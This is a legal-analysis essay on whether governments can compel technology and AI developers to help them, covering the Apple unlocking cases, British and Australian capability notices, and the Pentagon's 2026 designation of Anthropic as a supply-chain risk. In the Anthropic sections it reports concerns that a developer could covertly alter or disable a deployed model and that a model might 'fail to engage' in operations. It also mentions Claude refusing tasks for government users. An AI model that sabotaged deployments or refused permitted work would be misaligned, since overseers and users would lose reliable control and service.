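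No appeals court decided whether the All Writs Act can make a company write new software. The government asked a higher judge in Brooklyn to overrule Orenstein and filed a new memorandum, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. In April 2016 someone supplied Feng's passcode, and the government dropped that case too. Orenstein's opinion remains the most thorough judicial discussion of the question, but other judges don't have to follow it.

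Courts have continued to use the Act to order companies to give help they can already provide. Forbes reported in 2020 that the FBI had used it to make Sabre, which processes travel bookings, report a wanted man's travel as it happened. Other judges have been less willing. One denied the New York wiretap application in 2017, and in 2018, according to Reuters, a judge in California declined to hold Facebook in contempt for refusing to tap voice calls on Messenger, though that dispute seems to have depended on the Wiretap Act. In 2017, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld an order under the All Writs Act that required a suspect to decrypt his own hard drives, but a suspect is much more closely connected to a case than a manufacturer is.

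The public record is probably incomplete, because these applications are often under seal. In 2023 an appeals court rejected Forbes's attempt to unseal some of them.

The government has also had less reason to seek a court ruling on the question. After a gunman killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, Attorney General William Barr publicly demanded that Apple help open the gunman's two iPhones. The FBI got into them on its own within five months, without an order compelling Apple to help. Companies now sell phone-cracking tools to police departments, which reduces the government's need to compel phone makers but does not protect the phones' owners.

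### Code as compelled speech

Apple argued that code is speech, so an order to write and sign code compels speech, which the First Amendment normally forbids. It claimed that by leaving a back door out of its software it had expressed a view about "data security and the privacy of citizens", and that the government wanted it to write software expressing the opposite view. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Apple, argued that the signature mattered most, because by signing software Apple publicly vouches for it.

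Courts had already accepted that code can be speech, mostly in cases where the government tried to stop people publishing it. The U.S. Department of Justice answered Apple with several arguments:

- The legal system constantly makes people say things against their will, as when a witness testifies.
- A passcode counter does a job, and courts give the functional side of code less protection.
- Apple could write the code however it liked, so long as it worked.
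- Nobody outside Apple would ever see it, so there was no audience for any message.
- Any speech was incidental to conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Supreme Court upheld a law that made law schools host military recruiters, since nobody would take this as an endorsement of military policy.

These replies are strong against Apple. A rule about how many guesses a phone allows expresses very little, and after Cook's letter nobody could have thought Apple approved of the software. Apple's argument about the signature is better, but a signature that one phone checks automatically is a weak testimonial. The claim would probably have failed, and Apple sensibly put it after its arguments about the statute.

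### Training as speech

The same replies work less well against an order to retrain a chatbot, because an order to remove its refusals would dictate part of what it says. Some developers also write down the values they are training for. Anthropic, for example, publishes a long document describing the character it wants Claude to have, and choosing between such documents looks a lot like editing.

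The best recent authority for developers is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and ranks other people's posts under its own content standards, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a balance it prefers. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, questioned whether a person with First Amendment rights would still be making the choice if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left it to decide what counted.

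Scholars disagree along similar lines. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects models' output, partly because companies shape it and partly because users have a right to read it and use it in their own speech. Peter Salib answers in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a developer builds a system able to say almost anything and does not mean any particular thing it says. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue in *Speech Certainty* (2025) that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it, and that developers don't know what their models will say. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined, at that early stage, to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech.

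Much of this debate concerns a model's outputs, whereas an order to retrain concerns the training that shapes them. The arguments of Salib and of Austin and Levy are strongest when a model says something its developer never foresaw. They are weaker when the state orders a developer to undo training that deliberately taught the model to decline a task, because the developer knew exactly what it was choosing. On the other side, Volokh and his co-authors rely heavily on users' right to read, which does not help the developer when the only user is the agency demanding the change.

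The outcome would probably depend on the details of the demand. Suppose the agency with the smuggling backlog orders a version that will profile named people, for its own analysts, on its own machines. The government could say that it wants a working tool, that it is the only audience, and that no one will mistake the profiles for the developer's opinions. A judge could easily accept that, because courts have been more tolerant of compelled statements that only a government body will read. If the agency instead ordered the developer to stop its public chatbot from criticizing the program, the developer would have a very good case, because the state would be suppressing a view it disliked in front of an audience of millions.

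## Building in access: the British and Australian notice laws

In 2016, Judge Orenstein refused to make Apple unlock a phone, mainly because Congress had considered such a power and never granted it. Britain's Parliament granted one that same year, in the Investigatory Powers Act, and Australia's followed in 2018. A company that receives a notice under either law can't argue that the legislature withheld the power. It can still argue that ministers used the power badly or, in Britain, that the power breaches human rights law.

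### How a British notice works

A technical capability notice requires a company to stay able to help the police and intelligence agencies. They still need a separate warrant or authorization to get a particular person's messages, and the notice ensures that the company can produce them when it receives one. The schedules to the UK government's draft *Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2017*, laid before Parliament, list the obligations that ministers thought reasonable to impose. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, these can include removing encryption that the company itself applied.

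A secretary of state, usually the Home Secretary, issues the notice. Under Part 9 of the Act, the minister must consider it necessary to ensure that the company "or another relevant operator" can assist. Parliament later added the quoted words, which let a notice to one firm secure access through another. The minister must also consider the notice proportionate, after consulting the company and weighing the benefits, the number of users affected, the cost and the technical feasibility.

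A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision. The commissioner asks whether the minister reached it lawfully and reasonably, a lighter test than deciding the matter afresh. The Act gives the company no right to address the commissioner. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to approve the notice.

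A company that objects can refer the notice back to the minister, who must consult a technical advisory board and a judicial commissioner before confirming it. The company doesn't have to take the disputed steps during this review. But since Parliament amended the Act in 2024, the company may not make changes in the meantime that would reduce the authorities' existing access. The 2024 amendments also let ministers order a company to warn them before it makes such changes, and widened the definition of an operator to cover corporate groups whose systems are abroad.

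A company that still refuses faces a court injunction. Ministers can serve a notice on a foreign company, but the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets courts enforce it abroad only if it relates to interception or to communications data, such as who contacted whom. Recipients need the minister's permission to reveal that a notice exists. The Act sets no end date for this secrecy. Unlike the American rules on national security letters, it also doesn't require the government to justify the secrecy in court when the company objects.

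### Apple withdraws a feature

On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had served Apple with a notice in January demanding a blanket ability to read fully encrypted material. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The setting keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the files even when it receives a lawful request (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

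Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain but kept it everywhere else. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, Apple gave existing users in Britain time to turn it off. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reported that the setting was still unavailable in Britain, though iMessage and FaceTime remained end-to-end encrypted there.

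Martin thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting. That seems right for people in Britain, but the notice reportedly covered users worldwide, so withdrawing the setting in one country couldn't have satisfied it.

The government argues that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has used to help the police for years. This distinguishes the case from 2016, when the FBI wanted software that didn't exist. The distinction is weaker for people who had already turned the setting on, because Apple had given up access to their files and would have had to regain it.

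### Twenty-one months to confirm a notice

Apple brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Secretary asked the tribunal not to list the hearing, so that even the existence of the claim would stay secret. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called a hearing that nobody knew about "a truly extraordinary step" and listed it without the parties' names. On April 7, 2025, the judges allowed publication of the names and the subject of the case. They rejected the Home Secretary's view of the risk to national security, although they considered themselves bound to accept it unless it was irrational or legally flawed.

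The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim that October because of a change in circumstances, without deciding whether the notice was lawful. Figueiredo (2026) observed in *End of Apple’s UK encryption dispute sheds little light* that the dispute had given other companies little guidance. A parallel claim by two individuals and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty continued. The tribunal planned to hear it on *assumed facts*, meaning the parties would argue as if a notice existed without saying whether one did. Privacy International complained in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard* that this forced the parties to "sustain the fiction" that there was no order. The tribunal also refused to let WhatsApp join the case.

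In July 2026 Apple brought a second claim. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) heard the argument about secrecy that September in three parts, one in public, one without the campaign groups, and one without either the groups or Apple. A Home Office witness said that officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied any notice. The Times had cited "Home Office sources" for its report, and the Home Office said it had investigated and identified no government source. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the Home Office gave no details of this investigation and produced no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused harm.

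On November 19 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The judges inferred that the government itself had authorized the press briefings, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case. The government had also let Apple brief American officials, so it had already abandoned the policy it was defending.

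There is a reasonable case for neither confirming nor denying that a notice exists. If ministers deny the notices that don't exist, their silence reveals the ones that do, and criminals learn which services to avoid. But the tribunal found that adversaries could already find elsewhere anything they would learn from confirmation. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had argued in 2018 that the details of any such access scheme would probably become public.

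In this ruling, the judges tested a national security claim instead of accepting it. But their decision depended on leaks and on a public quarrel between two governments, and a smaller company whose notice stayed out of the press would have had much less evidence to show them. The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal has noted that the government can withdraw or settle a case to avoid confirming anything. The judges expect to hear the main case in the first half of 2027.

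The claimants' best authority at that trial may be *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a Russian duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for everyone. British courts must take such rulings into account but don't have to follow them. The government can answer that Russian law lacked the independent approval that British law requires. Independent approval addresses abuse by officials but not the risk that hackers will find whatever weakness the company builds.

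### What Washington changed

Foreign pressure seems to have changed the British demand before any court did. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in February 2025 of her "grave concern" about Americans' data. President Trump compared the notice to "something that you hear about with China". In July a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On August 19 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data.

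The Financial Times reported on October 1 that Britain had issued a new notice in September covering only British users. Two senior British figures told the paper that the US administration was no longer pressing Britain to rescind the order. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* says it is not publicly known whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

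So American pressure apparently stopped once it had won protection for Americans. A foreign government has little reason to use its influence for another country's citizens, and its interest depends on who holds office. British secrecy also limited who in Washington could take part, because Apple needed a British minister's permission to discuss the matter with American legislators. Shortly before the 2026 hearing, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the attorney general, the vice president and their staff but barred it from discussing the matter in detail with Congress.

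An American AI developer that received a British or Australian notice could hope for the same kind of help. If the order came from Washington, the developer would have to look to allied governments, which have much less leverage over the United States than it has over them.

### Australia's three instruments

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed in December 2018, gives agencies three ways to get help:

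- A *technical assistance request* asks for voluntary help and protects the company from civil lawsuits for giving it.
- A *technical assistance notice*, from the head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO or of a police force, compels help that the company can already give.
- A *technical capability notice*, from the attorney general with the communications minister's approval, compels the company to build a new capability.

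The official who issues a compulsory notice must be satisfied that it is reasonable and proportionate, and that complying is practicable and technically feasible. No judge has to approve it. Before a capability notice is issued, the company normally gets 28 days of consultation and can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge. The attorney general must consider their report but can reject it. A company that disobeys a notice risks a fine, which was about A$10 million when the law passed, and anyone who reveals a notice without authority risks five years in prison. As in Britain, agencies still need a warrant to get the messages themselves.

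Australia's law bars officials from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into electronic protection such as encryption, or stopping it from fixing one. A systemic weakness is one that affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person, if this isn't likely to endanger anyone else's information. A capability notice also can't require a company to build a way to remove its own encryption. On that reading, an Australian minister couldn't have issued the notice that Britain reportedly gave Apple.

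But the Act doesn't settle whether a class of technology means all smartphones or one model of iPhone. The software the FBI wanted from Apple in 2016 was meant for one phone, which sounds selective, but a judge would still have to decide whether the orders likely to follow would make it a danger to other people's information.

Police agencies made seven requests for voluntary help in the months after the law passed, 11 in the year to June 2020 and 26 in the year after that, according to official reports, which record no compulsory notices in that period. ASIO's figures are classified. The low numbers may mean the compulsory powers are unnecessary, or that companies agree to requests because they know a notice could follow. In 2024 ASIO's director-general, Mike Burgess, was still publicly appealing to technology companies for help with encrypted messages, which suggests the law hadn't solved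 the problem it was meant to solve.

James Renwick, then the official monitor of Australia's national security laws, reviewed the Act in 2020. He found the powers necessary but recommended that an independent tribunal led by a retired judge approve the compulsory notices, as judicial commissioners do in Britain. He also wanted a clearer definition of systemic weakness, with examples. Parliament's intelligence committee broadly supported the Act in its 2021 review, and by 2025 ministers and agency heads were still issuing notices without independent approval.

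### The same six questions in three countries

| Question | US: All Writs Act order | Britain: technical capability notice | Australia: technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes it? | A judge, at prosecutors' request | A minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | The attorney general, with another minister's approval |
| What is the standard? | Necessary or appropriate, and agreeable to legal usage | Necessary and proportionate | Reasonable, proportionate, practicable and feasible |
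| Who can challenge it? | The company | The company and campaign groups | The company |
| Does review come first? | Yes, if the company objects in time | Partly; existing access must continue | Partly; the assessors' advice isn't binding |
| Does the public learn? | Sometimes; many orders are sealed | Only with permission, a ruling or a leak | Usually only as a yearly count |
| What does refusal cost? | Contempt of court | An injunction, then contempt | A large fine |

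The British procedure has more safeguards on paper than the American one, and the campaign groups could sue without proving that anyone had read their files. But American judges first asked whether the government had the power at all, and Apple could explain its refusal publicly. Under the British and Australian laws, that question is mostly settled, so the dispute is about proportionality, on which judges defer more to ministers.

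### Whether the laws cover a chatbot

No British or Australian court has publicly decided whether an AI developer can receive a notice, but both countries' definitions of who can receive one look broader than the American ones.

Britain's law applies to anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the country, which includes a service that helps them create, manage or store communications. It defines communications to include signals between "a person and a thing", so typing to a machine would probably count.

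Australia's law covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in the country, and anyone who develops software for such a service. It clearly covers the provider of a hosted chatbot. It might also cover a developer that only publishes its model weights for others to run, whereas the British definition would be hard to apply to a firm that provides no service.

### Whether a model's behavior is a technical capability

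An order to keep chats readable would be closest to Apple's case. Apple runs some of its AI models on servers designed so that its staff can't see what users type. If a chatbot developer planned to adopt a similar design, a British minister could order it to keep its ability to read chats for the authorities. Like Apple, the developer would then have to withhold a safer product from its British customers.

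A demand to change what the model says fits the British text less well. Suppose the agency wants the chatbot to steer the freight broker in Mombasa toward naming his suppliers. A British notice must secure help with warrants and authorizations for obtaining communications and data. The agency could cite its equipment interference warrants and argue that a modified chatbot is one way to obtain the broker's messages. The developer could reply, as it could under Section 702, that collecting messages doesn't include prompting them, which is again the more natural reading.

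In Australia the government would have a better argument, because the Act's list of acceptable help includes modifying the characteristics of a service. The ban on systemic weaknesses might not protect the developer, because it concerns electronic protection, and a model's refusal to interrogate users does not seem to be a form of that. The developer could reply that the Act's definition of electronic protection is open-ended and that refusals protect users, but no court has tested that argument.

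The agency would want a retrained model that profiles people from its backlog of intercepted messages. A British capability notice fits badly, since the agency already has the messages. But the same part of the Act also provides for *national security notices*, which can require a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to provide services that help an intelligence agency work more securely or effectively. Conduct under such a notice counts as lawful for all purposes. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and it can't replace a warrant, but these limits wouldn't obviously stop an order to process messages that the agency holds lawfully. The order could apply to a developer based in London, but probably not to one that only sells to Britain from California.

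Neither country's law mentions model weights. A British agency would have to call them a facility or service, which seems strained for a file that an official could copy and keep. An Australian agency could call them "technical information", which the Act lets agencies demand. If a judge agreed, the agency wouldn't need a capability notice, because the developer already has the weights. The head of ASIO could demand them with an assistance notice, without prior approval from anyone outside the agency.

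## Punishing a refusal: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A British or Australian notice orders a company to help and carries a penalty for disobeying. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with an order under the Defense Production Act but never issued one, so the company remained legally free to refuse. The day after Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

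Officials coerce a firm without an order when they leave it free to refuse but make refusing so expensive that most firms would give in. The financial cost can be far higher than the fine for disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act. In the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin cites Anthropic's estimate that the measures against it, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". (The department now calls itself the Department of War.)

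Coercion of this kind can be hard to tell from ordinary purchasing, because any supplier that loses a large customer suffers.

### Declining to buy and retaliating

Suppose the agency with the smuggling backlog asks a developer to drop its surveillance clause, and the developer refuses. The agency can let the contract run out and buy a rival's model, because no firm has a right to the government's business. Its director can also tell reporters that the developer was being unreasonable. But if he warns the developer's other customers that they will lose their own government contracts unless they stop doing business with that firm, he is using the state's power over them to punish the developer.

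The Supreme Court dealt with pressure on third parties in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had pressed banks and insurers to stop dealing with it after a school shooting in 2018, and had offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it did so. The justices unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. They held that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not threaten official action to punish or suppress its speech. This applied even though Vullo had allegedly targeted the group's business relationships and not its speech directly.

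The government can also violate the First Amendment by canceling a contract. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that it may not drop a contractor for speaking on a matter of public concern, unless its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. Judges ask whether speech was a substantial motive for the cancellation. If it was, the government can still win by showing that it would have canceled the contract anyway.

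This test protects criticism better than refusal. A developer that turns down a contract term and says nothing in public hasn't obviously spoken, so a judge may conclude that the government punished it only for the refusal. The two courts that heard Anthropic's cases disagreed on this point.

### From contract to blacklist

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The looser usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always contained the two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that these limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop it. The department had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting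 and had no record of a supply chain concern before March 2, 2026.

In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged courteous emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that legislators hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

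Hegseth's deadline was 5 p.m. on February 27, and Amodei refused publicly the day before. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, Trump posted his order to the agencies on Truth Social, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase Claude out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out. Hegseth posted a little over an hour later. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk, and declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Both men demanded continued service from a company they were expelling, but neither cited a law that required it, and Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition.

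Hegseth signed two formal determinations on March 3, each under a different statute, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts.

| Measure | What it barred | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Use of Claude by any federal agency | February 27 to March 26 |
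| Hegseth's post | Any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | February 27 to March 26 |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's work, as contractor or subcontractor, on national security systems | March 4 to March 26 |
| Section 4713 designation | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | From March 4; still in force in mid-November |

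The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic. His post still led law firms to suggest that contractors reconsider their dealings with the company, and more than 100 corporate customers to contact it with worries about being associated with it. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in March that the Section 3252 designation was much narrower than the post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said that contractors could use Claude for other clients and even, under a general license, to write software for military systems. But they would not agree to an injunction against the post.

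### Two statutes and two courts

Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized electronics industry was exposing military networks to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The exclusion must address a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

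Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lists similar threats, but they can come from "any person", not only an adversary, and the list ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of the older law's "otherwise subvert". An agency normally has to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The agency can shorten this procedure if there is an urgent national security need, and Hegseth declared that there was.

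*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier challenging a designation under the 2018 law must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation, along with the two posts, before a trial judge in San Francisco. It filed both cases on March 9. This put the company at a disadvantage because the government "only had to win once", as *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes.

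The interim rulings differed. On March 26, 17 days after the filing, Lin blocked both posts and the Section 3252 designation, while leaving the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The judges acknowledged that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they gave more weight to the prospect of a court managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They sped up the case, but the designation still applied for more than six months before a court decided whether it was lawful.

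### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. On retaliation, she concluded, citing *Vullo*, that Anthropic was speaking on a matter of public concern when it explained its two limits. The government had argued that a dispute over contract terms involves no speech. She inferred motive largely from what officials had written. Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

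The government replied that it would have acted anyway, because Anthropic had promoted AI safety for years and faced these measures only after it refused the terms. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years while praising Claude. The government had also told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. She reasoned that, if so, signing would not have spared the company the measures.

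That is a good answer, but some of the record supports the government. Hegseth first threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract terms. Amodei had by then published an essay on AI abuses by democracies and given an interview to the New York Times, so his speech may well have influenced the threat. Still, the threat looks more like a penalty for refusing those terms than retaliation for criticism.

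The government also asked for the more lenient test that applies when it acts as a customer. Lin held that ordering private companies to shun Anthropic is not something a customer does, and that Anthropic would win under that test too.

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the government takes something away. The company had lost the right to compete for federal work and been labeled an adversary, without warning. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had held that the Pentagon owed Hesai, a sensor maker, notice before listing it as a Chinese military company, and Lin saw no reason to give Anthropic less protection.

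Notice would have given Anthropic a chance to correct a mistake before the designation. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. According to undisputed evidence, it could not, because a deployed model doesn't change, Anthropic has no access to it, and a new version replaces it only after testing by the department and its cloud providers. The government dropped the claim during the litigation.

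Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, so a supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not meet its definition. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared less intrusive measures unavailable without discussing any. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

She also found the designation arbitrary, because officials had come up with the justification after making the decision. Michael dated his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post. On March 4, the day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

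Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. Lin held that a president does not violate the Constitution just by exceeding a statute, and that Anthropic's passing references to procurement law and Congress's power over spending were not enough. Lin stopped the agencies from carrying out the order because it punished speech and came without notice. A president who gave another developer a hearing first, and did not punish it for its opinions, might be able to issue much the same order.

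### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Section 4713 designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The central dispute was over the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that it must refer to hostile acts because it ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates its own product because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling this a "certainty" while accepting that the company acted "with noble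 intentions". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read the law as concerning what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons.

The reading is grammatically defensible. Congress wrote "any person", and it put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate". The difference in wording also lets the ruling coexist with Lin's reading of Section 3252. But every supplier arranges or controls how its product works. Even the supplier of a drone whose software prevents it from flying near airports would meet this definition. The law would then be limited only by its other conditions, which are that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Judges defer to the secretary most on those points. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking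 for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

The majority was also deferential in how it treated the facts. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and a disagreement over its use in an overseas operation. RedState reports that Anthropic itself submitted media reports for the record that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

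Both incidents look like weaker evidence in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's role in the military operation, but the government identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before February 27 that the company had no objection. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would actually interfere, while the majority applied a much easier standard and asked only whether the secretary's worry was reasonable.

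The two courts are harder to reconcile on speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its advocacy. Lin had found that Anthropic's criticism was the principal reason for the measures before her. The courts reviewed different designations, but the same officials imposed both in the same week, after the same dispute.

The majority also rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let the company contest them afterwards. It considered the procedural shortfalls harmless, since hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That may be true, but this reasoning benefits officials who have already made up their minds. It was also odd for Hegseth to claim urgency when he wanted to keep using Claude for six months. The department could answer that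 replacing a model in a classified system takes time, so it needed to start at once.

Henderson thought Congress had passed the law to deal with threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. At the May hearing she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her description of the choice seems accurate, though the majority would reply that the secretary must still find a real risk each time.

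The ruling may also encourage developers to sell the military a model that will do anything and put limits only in the usage policy, because the majority found the manipulation in Claude's training. Such a model would be easier to misuse, and this approach might not protect the developer, because the majority treated Anthropic's contract terms as a sign of what the company might train into later versions.

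### Can a commander depend on such a supplier?

The government argues that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide military policy, and that a commander who plans an operation around a product has to know in advance that it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, describes the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses the product, not about any use it had planned.

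The argument is stronger for AI models because they are hard to inspect. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Testing can't prove that a model has no hidden tendency to resist certain tasks. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in this respect than any other developer's, and Lin considered that important. But a supplier that has publicly refused certain lawful uses gives a buyer more reason to worry than one that has accepted them all, and she seems to have given this too little weight.

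Anthropic answered that it had never claimed to make military decisions. In its view, a supplier may decline to sell a product for work the product can't do safely. This argument is persuasive for weapons. A manufacturer who says that a helicopter part will fail above a certain load isn't dictating strategy, and Anthropic knows better than the Pentagon how often Claude makes mistakes. The argument is less persuasive for surveillance, because Amodei objected partly that the law permits too much. Congress has a better claim than a company to settle that question, though it hadn't done so.

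Even at its strongest, the government's argument mainly justifies buying from another vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that he had many other vendors, so the company could veto only the use of Claude. The department does need a way to keep Claude out of its contractors' products, since a commander could otherwise come to depend on it without knowing. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could handle this, but a formal exclusion is probably more reliable. None of this explains why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor couldn't use it for civilian customers.

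The government's conduct also fits poorly with its fears. Since April, officials have discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using it. The government could reasonably distinguish cyber defense from combat, where a refusal could cost lives immediately. But in the California case it was defending a finding that Anthropic might sabotage its own software, and a buyer who believed that would be unlikely to want the company's newest model on an intelligence agency's systems.

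When several good models are on the market, the state loses little if one developer refuses. The argument about a supplier's veto would be much stronger if one firm had a model that nobody else could match.

### The cases in late 2026

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's decisions on due process. Anthropic's best support for the due process argument seems to be the Hesai ruling, issued five weeks before the panel's decision.

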